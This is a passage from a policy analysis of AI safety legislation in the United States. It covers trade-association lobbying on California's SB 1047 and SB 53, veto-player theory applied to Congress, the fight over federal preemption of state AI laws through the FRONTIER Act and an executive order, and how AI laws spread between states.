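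The paper shows how much an umbrella group's position can depend on procedure. In early 1962 the board of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce passed an emergency resolution backing most of President Kennedy's trade bill. The resolution would bind the Chamber only until members could vote at their annual meeting. The Chamber became one of the bill's most effective supporters, while its usual ally, the National Association of Manufacturers, took no position.

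In 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of large financial companies, changed its membership instead. Its board restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the insurer whose chief executive was due to become the association's next chairman. This is like removing the first firm in the five-firm example and starting again, except that a board can just as easily remove the firms at 7 and 8.

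European umbrella groups often avoid internal disputes by choosing subjects on which their members already agree. Albareda Sanz and Fraussen interviewed the leaders of more than thirty such groups for *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*. When members disagreed, leaders tried to reconcile them privately. If that failed, one leader explained, the group would either report both views or delete the point from its response. So if an association doesn't mention outside audits, for example, its members may have disagreed seriously about them.

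Many members never take part. One leader estimated that 30 to 40% of members, mostly the largest or richest, got involved in all or many of the group's positions. Leaders often treated silence from the rest as approval. That is convenient, but the members with the fewest staff are the most likely to miss a consultation on something that matters to them. In the example, if the firms at 6 and 7 stay silent, even a fair majority vote produces a position of 4 instead of 6.

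### Why an association may oppose rules that its members support

The gap between associations and firms is best documented in climate policy. InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) covers nearly 200 European companies and 80 industry associations. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying was fully in line with climate science rose from 3% to 23% among companies and from 2% to 12% among associations. BusinessEurope, the main cross-industry federation, still received one of the lowest grades.

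InfluenceMap campaigns on corporate climate lobbying and grades companies and associations against its own standard, so its figures need some caution. The companies it follows are also not a sample of the associations' members. BusinessEurope's members are national federations, which represent many firms besides the large ones InfluenceMap follows, and those firms may well be less keen on climate rules. Associations' positions can also change. The European Round Table for Industry, which represents the leaders of very large companies, rose from a D+ to a C+ over the same period.

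InfluenceMap blames a lowest-common-denominator effect, by which it means that a few members, often from the fossil fuel industry, lobby hardest and pull the association towards their position. Unlike the unanimity problem, this does not require any member to have a veto. It can happen simply because the other members care less or are busy with something else.

A third explanation is that a firm may want to oppose a rule without being seen to do so, and an association lets it share the blame with its competitors. In 2020 Volkswagen worked against stricter EU exhaust standards through two car industry associations and made no public statement of its own. A year later it openly favoured strict carbon dioxide targets, which suited its plans for electric cars, while powerful car associations lobbied against a ban on combustion engines.

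Scores for the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies fit this explanation. When a firm and its associations both took a position on the same kind of policy, firms that sell to the public took the greener position in 72% of cases, compared with 63% for other firms. Whether consumer-facing firms stayed silent also depended more on their associations' position. They were silent about a third of the time when their associations lobbied strongly against a climate policy, but only 4% of the time when their associations strongly supported one. For other firms the figures were 26% and about 10%.

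These comparisons can't prove that fear of customers caused the silence, but survey experiments with about 3,600 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy make it plausible. Respondents said they were less willing to buy from a company that had lobbied against climate policy, and reacted much less when an industry association had done the same lobbying. The survey asked about an airline, and people may act differently when they book a flight.

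If a loud minority runs the association, legislators can learn more about what the industry would accept from the members' own statements than from the association's position. The reverse is true if members are using the association to oppose rules they support in public.

Developers of consumer chatbots have a reason to hide behind umbrella groups, because they sell to a public that is wary of AI. Technology companies may have done the same in earlier policy fights. When Maggie O'Neil, a state legislator in Maine, sponsored a strict data privacy bill, organisations lobbied on behalf of Facebook, Google and Amazon, and she told Pluribus News that she very rarely heard from the companies directly.

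### What technology associations say about AI bills

At least a dozen technology trade groups, often with overlapping memberships, lobby in American state capitals, according to Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*. They include TechNet, a network of nearly 90 companies, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Representation is therefore fragmented even among the umbrella groups.

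They nonetheless all opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), which other organisations signed, accepted that promoting AI safety was critical but objected to the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), saw a proper role for government but called this bill premature. SIIA and CTA, associations for the software and consumer technology industries, claimed in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) to represent thousands of companies. Eight more organisations, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

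The developers were less united than the associations, as the headline of R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* shows. OpenAI opposed the bill in its own name, so its position matched that of the associations. Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, a position no association on the list took.

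The split became clearer over SB 53 the following year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Anthropic supported the bill, the first large AI company to do so according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

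Anthropic's support shows that the associations did not speak for every frontier developer. It would show that an association overrode one of its own members only if Anthropic belonged to that association at the time. It is also weak evidence about the other developers, who may have been content to let the associations object for them.

Anthropic and CCIA hardly differ on the principle of national rules. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it still preferred federal regulation to a "patchwork of state regulations", which is also CCIA's main argument. But with nothing passed by Congress, Anthropic was willing to accept a state law, while CCIA continues to oppose such laws one at a time. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

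CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, mainly that faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The article also reports that CCIA was not among nine organisations whose praise for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier developers, appeared in a sponsor's announcement, but this does not mean that CCIA opposes the bill.

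When OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, it moved further from the associations that had resisted the original. But publicly opposing a reporting law would have been awkward after the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI may have changed its mind or may only have been protecting its reputation, as Volkswagen does by staying quiet about exhaust standards. How OpenAI acts when a specific bill comes to a vote would be better evidence.

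Often there are no separate member positions to compare with the group's. CCIA (2025) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto AB 1064, a bill on children and chatbots, arguing that its definitions were too broad and that it would slow AI adoption. Readers can't tell from a joint letter like this whether any member dissented, or whether most of them had an opinion.

The five-firm example barely applies to some of these groups. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress told Pluribus News that their member companies have no vote on the groups' positions. The founder of Chamber of Progress, a former Google executive, describes himself as a pro-technology Democrat who wanted to join a debate among Democrats. Staff at such groups presumably choose the positions, within limits that the companies funding them will tolerate. Meta says it does not always agree with the groups it belongs to. It can repeat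 this if a group says something unpopular, and the group can still cite Meta's membership to add weight to its positions.

### Coalitions in favour of safety rules

The supporters of SB 53 also formed a coalition. The bill's three sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group; the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Labour organisations and other civil society groups joined them. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also named TechEquity Action, Secure AI Future and Common Sense Media.

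They agreed on the bill, which required safety frameworks and incident reports, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Groups worried about catastrophe would care most about the frameworks and reports, and unions about the whistleblower protections. The consortium that designs CalCompute reserves three of its 14 seats for labour and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. A package like this can hold a coalition together even when its members have different priorities.

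A split is most likely over the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which would almost never cover discrimination by an AI system, the main worry of one camp of AI regulation's supporters. Readers can't see that disagreement in a list of endorsements any more than in a trade association's letter, and they can't tell from the list which groups were enthusiastic and which merely had no objection.

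The coalition also accepted a much weaker bill than it started with. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. It also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish their risk assessments for models used only internally. The committee still recorded a large coalition in support.

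The five-firm example helps to explain this. When no rule exists yet, a group whose ideal is 8 still prefers a rule of 1 to none. Its opponents know this, so its threat to walk away is not very believable. Groups that want strict rules therefore bargain from a weak position over a first law, however united they are.

A legislator can still refuse a compromise. In the Pluribus News article, California Assembly member Josh Lowenthal describes a bill he wrote with Common Sense Media to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. He shelved it after the state senate cut the fine to $250,000 and made it harder to impose, because he thought the result was too weak. His decision makes sense if a weak law would use up the political will for a better one, but less sense if legislators tend to build on existing laws, as California began to do with SB 53 after the breach.

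### Whether an association can deliver its members

Officials may accept a weaker rule because an association promises that its members will follow it. If protection equals a rule's strictness multiplied by the share of firms that comply, a rule with a strictness of 2 that every firm follows gives 2 units of protection. A rule with a strictness of 6 gives more as long as over a third of firms comply. Under this assumption, the promise is rarely worth so large a concession.

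But the calculation treats firms as interchangeable, and one careless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, full compliance would be worth more than the calculation implies. The promise also matters most for voluntary rules, such as any that the Frontier Model Forum's members might adopt together, because a law binds firms whether or not their association supports it.

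The harder problem is whether an association can hold its members to what it has promised. For *Are EU Business Associations Governable?*, Greenwood and Webster (2000) interviewed senior staff at 50 European business associations about their ability to unite members and make them comply. Their most encouraging case was the drug industry's federation, EFPIA, which was cohesive enough to run self-regulation in place of public rules. Yet it had recently reorganised because members in Brussels were bypassing it to lobby the EU institutions directly.

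They thought the main obstacle was that the EU, unlike a corporatist state, could not give one association an official monopoly. A large company could easily leave an association or lobby through another channel. Some of the most active multinationals belonged to as many as thirty European associations at once, so any one association had little hold over them.

American technology associations seem even less able to bind their members to a common position. They compete and overlap, their largest members have their own lobbyists, and some don't let members vote on positions. A company that had no part in a decision has little reason to feel bound by it. Legislators who want a commitment from OpenAI or Google would do better to get it from the company itself.

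A bargain through associations can work where the government organises it and includes opposing interests. Hanegraaff and colleagues cite Denmark's "green tripartite", which brought business associations together with a major environmental group and prepared the way for a tax on farm emissions. Because the associations helped to produce a binding rule, the agreement did not depend only on their members' goodwill.

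California's concessions on SB 53 brought much less in return. Even after the amendments, the committee listed two business groups as opposed and three as opposed unless the bill was amended further. It is unclear from the list who asked for which amendment, and SB 53's author had his own reasons to keep the bill mild after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. One amendment limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Without that change, the law might well have treated the Hugging Face breach as a reportable loss of control.

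## Veto points in Washington and the attempt to override state AI laws

Since 2025, one campaign has pushed Congress to pass a national AI safety law, and another has pushed it to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Neither had succeeded by early December 2026, although one party had controlled both chambers and the presidency throughout. Both campaigns need the consent of the same people, who disagree about how strict AI rules should be.

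### How veto players block change

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of this problem in *Veto Players* (2002). A proposal becomes law only if every veto player prefers it to the current law. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that meet this condition the winset. If the winset is empty, the law stays as it is, even if nobody likes it.

In a hypothetical example, AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 10, and the present law is at 1. The president's ideal is 3, the House's is 5 and the Senate's is 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The president would accept anything between 1 and 5, because 5 is as far above his ideal as the present law is below it. The House would accept anything between 1 and 9, and the Senate anything above 1. So all three prefer any law between 1 and 5 to the present one.

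Adding a fourth veto player cannot widen the range, because the first three still have to agree. If the fourth player's ideal is 6, it will accept everything the other three accept, and the range stays the same. If its ideal is 2, it will refuse anything above 3, and the range shrinks to between 1 and 3.

The number of players matters less than the distance between their ideals. If the present law were at 4, the president would want to lower it and the other two would want to raise it, so nothing could pass. Any law between 3 and 9, the two most distant ideals, would be stuck in the same way. Adding ten more players with ideals in that range would make no difference. But if the Senate's ideal moved from 9 to 5, only laws between 3 and 5 would be stuck, even though there would still be three players.

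Tsebelis tested the theory in a 1999 article on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalition governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. These laws usually protect workers at employers' expense, which makes them a fair comparison for AI safety rules. However, coalition parties bargain under different conditions from Congress and a president.

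### Where a bill can stop

A bill in Congress usually needs a committee's approval before either chamber votes on it. Committees are not quite veto players, because 218 House members can force a bill to the floor by signing a petition. But these petitions rarely succeed, so a committee chair can usually kill a bill by ignoring it.

AI falls under many congressional committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training as well as safety, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors split it into separate bills instead. Eleven bills containing most of the package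 cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to two committees, and the Speaker will decide how long they have, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A rival bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, went to a third committee, Homeland Security. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system.

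The Speaker also largely controls which bills get a vote. In September, 107 House Democrats, who were in the minority and could not schedule a vote themselves, urged the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the chamber's break so that members could vote on AI safety measures (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The president can then veto a bill that passes Congress, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

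The November 2026 elections changed some of these positions. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Assuming for simplicity that every Democratic senator wants stricter AI rules than every Republican senator, a stricter national law needs all the Democrats and the four strictest Republicans, while a law that only weakens state rules needs all the Republicans and the 16 least strict Democrats. Any law between the ideals of the least strict of those four Republicans and the strictest of those 16 Democrats is safe from change in both directions.

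If the president vetoed a strict law, its supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override the veto. The vote wouldn't split neatly by party, because some Republicans want strict rules and some Democrats don't. Divisions among Republicans had already determined the outcome of the first attempts to override state AI laws.

### Two attempts to stop the states

In the first attempt, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Budget rules exclude provisions that have little to do with money, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funds. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* made the supporters' main argument, that AI crosses state lines and so needs a national rule.

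On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it. The moratorium needed only a simple majority, so the filibuster did not block it. Republicans held 53 seats, but enough of them objected, partly to protect state laws on children's safety, that their party could not pass it alone.

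In November 2025 President Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill". Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was considering it. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and a senator who would reject the ban by itself might accept it as part of that bill to save military pay. The tactic works only if opponents believe the ban's supporters would hold up the defence bill for it.

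Senior Republicans opposed the plan within days, as the headline of Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025) indicates. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told reporters on 1 December that the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to S&P Global (2025). The final defence bill did not include the proposal.

### What the president could do alone

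Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. The quotations come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), which profiles one of the order's main critics.

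An executive order directs federal officials, but it can't cancel a state statute. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised can do that. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with one of these. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can override state AI laws without Congress.

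The order still had some effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Yet the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline to identify the state laws it considered onerous. A vague threat may deter more legislators than a published list, because none can be sure their bill is safe. Still, the number of state AI bills kept growing nationwide. Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

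The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement within 90 days. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), the idea is that if a state makes a company alter its AI's outputs, the altered outputs might count as deceptive, and the federal ban on deception would then override the state law.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026, more than three months late, to seek comments on a draft. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect laws like SB 53, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't change what a model tells its users.

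On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Proskauer, the White House wanted Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the framework's requests, including protection for children, restraint on electricity prices and respect for intellectual property, but its list does not include catastrophic risk.

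Not all Republicans in Congress accepted a broad override either. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from the same month would displace state laws only where they conflict with its provisions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### Why a trade is possible

The state laws make federal change harder. Suppose they have raised the strictness of AI rules in practice from 0 to 3, and the two veto players furthest apart would ideally set it at 1 and 8. The lenient player would like a moratorium and the strict player would like a national safety law, but each prefers the current level to what the other wants. Before the states acted, both would have accepted a weak national law with a strictness of up to 2.

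They may still reach a deal if they care about something besides strictness. Suppose the lenient player dislikes having many different state rules as much as it would dislike 2 extra points of strictness. It would then accept a single national rule with a strictness of up to 5. If the strict player values the states' freedom to go further at 1 point, it would give up that freedom for any national rule above 4, so a rule between 4 and 5 would suit both. If it valued that freedom at 3 points, it would insist on a rule above 6, and there would be no deal.

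The June draft attempted a trade of this kind. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have faced twice-yearly audits by licensed outside organisations, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

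*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft could override the frontier developer laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office instead used the word "federalized", which suggests that the duties would have moved to the federal level.

Two technology associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any override of state authority over AI, though its president, Liz Shuler, welcomed serious efforts to regulate AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In the terms of the example, they valued state freedom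 too highly to give it up for the level of strictness the draft offered.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but without a time limit. Section 9 of the introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

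- transparency about catastrophic risks;
- third-party audits and independent verification;
- incident reporting.

States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over which AI their own agencies buy.

The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that a duty already in its law when Congress acts isn't new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors aimed the clause at laws such as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the text unchanged, a court would probably have to decide.

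The bill is stricter in several respects than the laws it would replace. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach might have qualified. OpenAI could still have disputed that the bill applied, because it covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and OpenAI had not released the one it was testing. Lieu's shutdown bill would probably not have covered the breach, since it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

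The FRONTIER Act also goes further on enforcement. Large developers would need an annual outside audit, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

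Its coverage depends mainly on spending. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in over $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore face the federal duties but escape California's heavier ones, which apply only above a much higher revenue threshold. The top federal tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue over the same three years.

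But officials could not lower these thresholds, only raise them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The federal ceiling on state rules would prevent states from filling the gap with their own audit or reporting requirements.

The bill would concentrate some authority and leave the rest divided. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, but states would lose the power to write such rules themselves.

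Another weakness is that the bill could override state laws before its own safety rules take effect. Large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety framework, while the section on state laws sets no start date of its own and would presumably apply at once. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. It also asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

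After the elections, Trahan changed the terms of the bargain in a new outline, released on 19 November. It proposed "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, was drafting his own testing and audit bill with a floor, and said he would reject a ceiling. The new outline brought Trahan closer to her party's incoming House majority, but Obernolte had not agreed to it.

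### Moratorium, ceiling and floor

The choice between these forms of preemption can matter as much as the federal rule itself. For example, three states might have AI rules with strictness levels of 0, 3 and 6.

| Federal action | State A | State B | State C | Average | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Moratorium without a federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal rule of 2 as a ceiling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
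| Federal rule of 2 as a floor | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Federal rule of 5 as a ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The strictest state's rule matters more than the average across states when it also protects people elsewhere, as an independent test of a model sold nationwide would. Even a federal ceiling of 5 would weaken that protection. The average matters more when a duty protects only the residents of the state that imposes it, and in that case a ceiling of 5 would be a clear improvement.

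In the table, a floor looks better than a ceiling when the federal rule is equally strict. The rule would probably be weaker under a floor, because the industry and its allies want uniformity in return for accepting a stricter one. The choice may then be between a ceiling of 5 and a floor of 2, or between a ceiling of 5 and no federal law.

A weak federal ceiling on state AI rules is not much better than a moratorium. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns against a federal standard too weak to protect people but broad enough to stop states from doing so. For the same reason, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, prefers a strong federal floor that leaves states free to respond to new harms.

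Veto-player theory gives another argument for a floor. If Congress set a ceiling of 5 while its most distant members preferred 1 and 8, no later Congress with the same divisions could change it, and AI may change much faster than the Senate's membership. The June draft dealt with this by limiting the override to three years, after which its supporters would have needed every veto player's agreement again to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would instead require regulators to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year.

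Floors also pose a practical problem when each law is stricter in a different way. A federal law might define incidents more broadly than New York's does but allow more than New York's 72 hours to report them. If New York's deadline survived on its own, developers would have to follow the stricter part of each law. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to weigh faster reporting against broader coverage, with no obvious common measure.

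### Who pays for many rules

Supporters of one national rule argue that separate state laws slow the spread of useful technology and make companies repeat the same work. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China.

CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper purchases from federal contractors and $561 billion from higher tax receipts due to AI-driven growth. About 94% of the estimated saving therefore depends on how much state laws would slow AI adoption and how much that would reduce economic growth.

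Another version of the estimate, by the same economist, Trevor Wagener, gives $65 billion in procurement savings and up to $204 billion in tax receipts over a decade. Its total is less than half that of the other version, although one of the two parts is higher.

Congress can learn little from either version about safety rules for frontier developers. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only a few of those concern frontier models. Most of the claimed saving would have to come from removing other laws, such as those on automated decisions about jobs or insurance.

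The FRONTIER Act would also do little to address the complaints of small businesses. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about rising litigation, and a California privacy rule on algorithms that could cost businesses over half a billion dollars. Those costs fall on companies that *use* AI in fields such as finance, health care and hiring, and the Act would leave state rules for those companies in place.

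Frontier safety laws apply to a few very rich developers. If all fifty states demanded separate safety reports, each costing a developer $1 million a year, a company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would pay $150 million over three years, or 1.5% of its AI spending. For a company at the bottom of the next tier down, the same reports would take 15%. That would be a serious burden, but only three states have such laws.

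State AI laws may cause more serious problems than added expense. A state could delay a product everywhere by requiring approval before release, and two states could impose requirements that no single model can meet. Federal officials also have access to classified intelligence about threats, which state officials lack. These are better reasons for a national rule than the cost of paperwork, and they matter more as state rules become stricter.

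Supporters of state authority reply that without state rules there have usually been no rules. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers a backstop on technology while Congress has stalled. Nat Purser, of the institute that supports outside audits, told the Associated Press that she had become more optimistic about a federal law, partly because aggressive state legislation had put pressure on Congress to act. If she is right, a moratorium would have removed much of the industry's reason to accept national safety rules.

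### Would one committee be faster?

After the November elections, Democrats argued over whether a single committee should handle AI legislation. Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost a leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

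Congress has tried both strong and weak select committees. In June 2002 the House created one for the bill to establish the Department of Homeland Security. It combined recommendations from existing committees into a single bill, which the House passed in little more than a month. The committee had power to write the legislation, and the parties largely agreed on the goal after the September 11 attacks.

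The House also set up a select committee on climate change in 2007, but gave it no power to write bills. The main climate bill went through the Energy and Commerce Committee and passed the House in 2009. It then stalled in the Senate, where supporters never found 60 votes. A stronger House committee would not have produced those votes.

An AI committee would therefore save time only if it took authority away from existing committees, which their leaders want to prevent. If it only added hearings, Congress would have another venue but no fewer obstacles. Committees also do not appear to be the main source of delay, since eleven of the bills from the June draft cleared a committee and then waited to reach the floor.

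Who chairs the committees may matter more than how many committees there are. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 groups asked the two leaders to give committee chairs only to members who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the technology industry's super PACs. Such appointments could remove an obstacle in each chamber without any new committee, but they would not supply the Republican votes needed to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

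On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption or on a new Senate committee. They agreed more on what a law should contain. Several proposals, some of them bipartisan, included mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation. Trump continued to resist anything he thought might slow the industry.

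## How AI safety laws spread from one US state to another

While Congress argued about overriding state AI laws, three states enacted laws on frontier developers: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The three laws share much of their wording. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it, a process that can spread a good rule quickly but can also spread a flawed one.

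### How policies travel between governments

In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) measured how quickly states adopted 88 programmes, from highway departments to civil rights laws. For each programme, a state scored 0 if it adopted first, 1 if it adopted last, and 0.5 if it adopted halfway between the first and last adoptions. Walker subtracted each state's average from 1, so a higher final score meant faster adoption. New York ranked first with 0.656, California third with 0.604, Illinois 13th with 0.521 and Mississippi last with 0.298.

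Walker argued that busy officials look for a comparable state that has already dealt with their problem and copy its answer. They can copy carelessly. Twenty states followed California's 1931 fair trade law word for word or nearly so, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. Another state's example can also make officials act sooner than they want to. When New York banned discrimination in employment in the 1940s, New Jersey's governor wanted more time to study the issue, but he acted because delay would have looked like a political manoeuvre.

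Walker included only programmes that at least twenty states had adopted, so frontier AI laws would not yet qualify. This threshold also leaves out ideas that a few states tried and the rest rejected. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) recount that later researchers also doubted that one score could describe a state, because the order of adoption varied so much between policy areas. Boehmke and Skinner's own ranking, based on 189 policies and described in PRI's *Study* (2012), put California first and Mississippi last.

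To find out why governments copy each other, Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They distinguished four channels:

- *Learning*: a city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- *Competition*: a city considers whether customers and businesses would move to its neighbours.
- *Imitation*: a city copies one it wants to resemble, without much regard for the results.
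- *Coercion*: a higher level of government pushes the city to act, or stops it.

| Channel | What had happened elsewhere | A city's odds of adopting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Similar local rules covered another 10% of the state's population | 49% higher |
| Competition | Many more people nearby lived without the rule (one standard deviation) | 33% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city already had the rule | About three times as high |
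| Coercion | The state had passed a similar law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state had barred local rules | 94% lower |

These figures come from separate tests of each channel. With all four channels in one model, a bigger neighbour's example multiplied the odds by only about 1.6, because much of the apparent imitation was learning from other cities. The effect of imitation was also nearly 50% smaller after two years. Larger cities learned more from others and imitated less.

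Shipan and Volden's measure of learning doesn't carry over well to AI. They counted how many people the rules covered, not whether officials had looked at any evidence. That was reasonable for smoking restrictions, because health research showed that they worked and cities rarely repealed them. Nobody has comparable evidence about frontier AI laws, so a run of adoptions would show that states copy each other, but not that they have learned anything.

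Competition probably matters less for frontier AI than for smoking in restaurants. A smoker can drive to the next town, but a developer can't escape Illinois's law by moving its headquarters to Texas, because the law covers large developers that deploy a frontier model even partly in Illinois. Coercion by the federal government matters more. It once threatened to withhold highway money from states that didn't raise their drinking age, whereas the Trump administration has used broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI.

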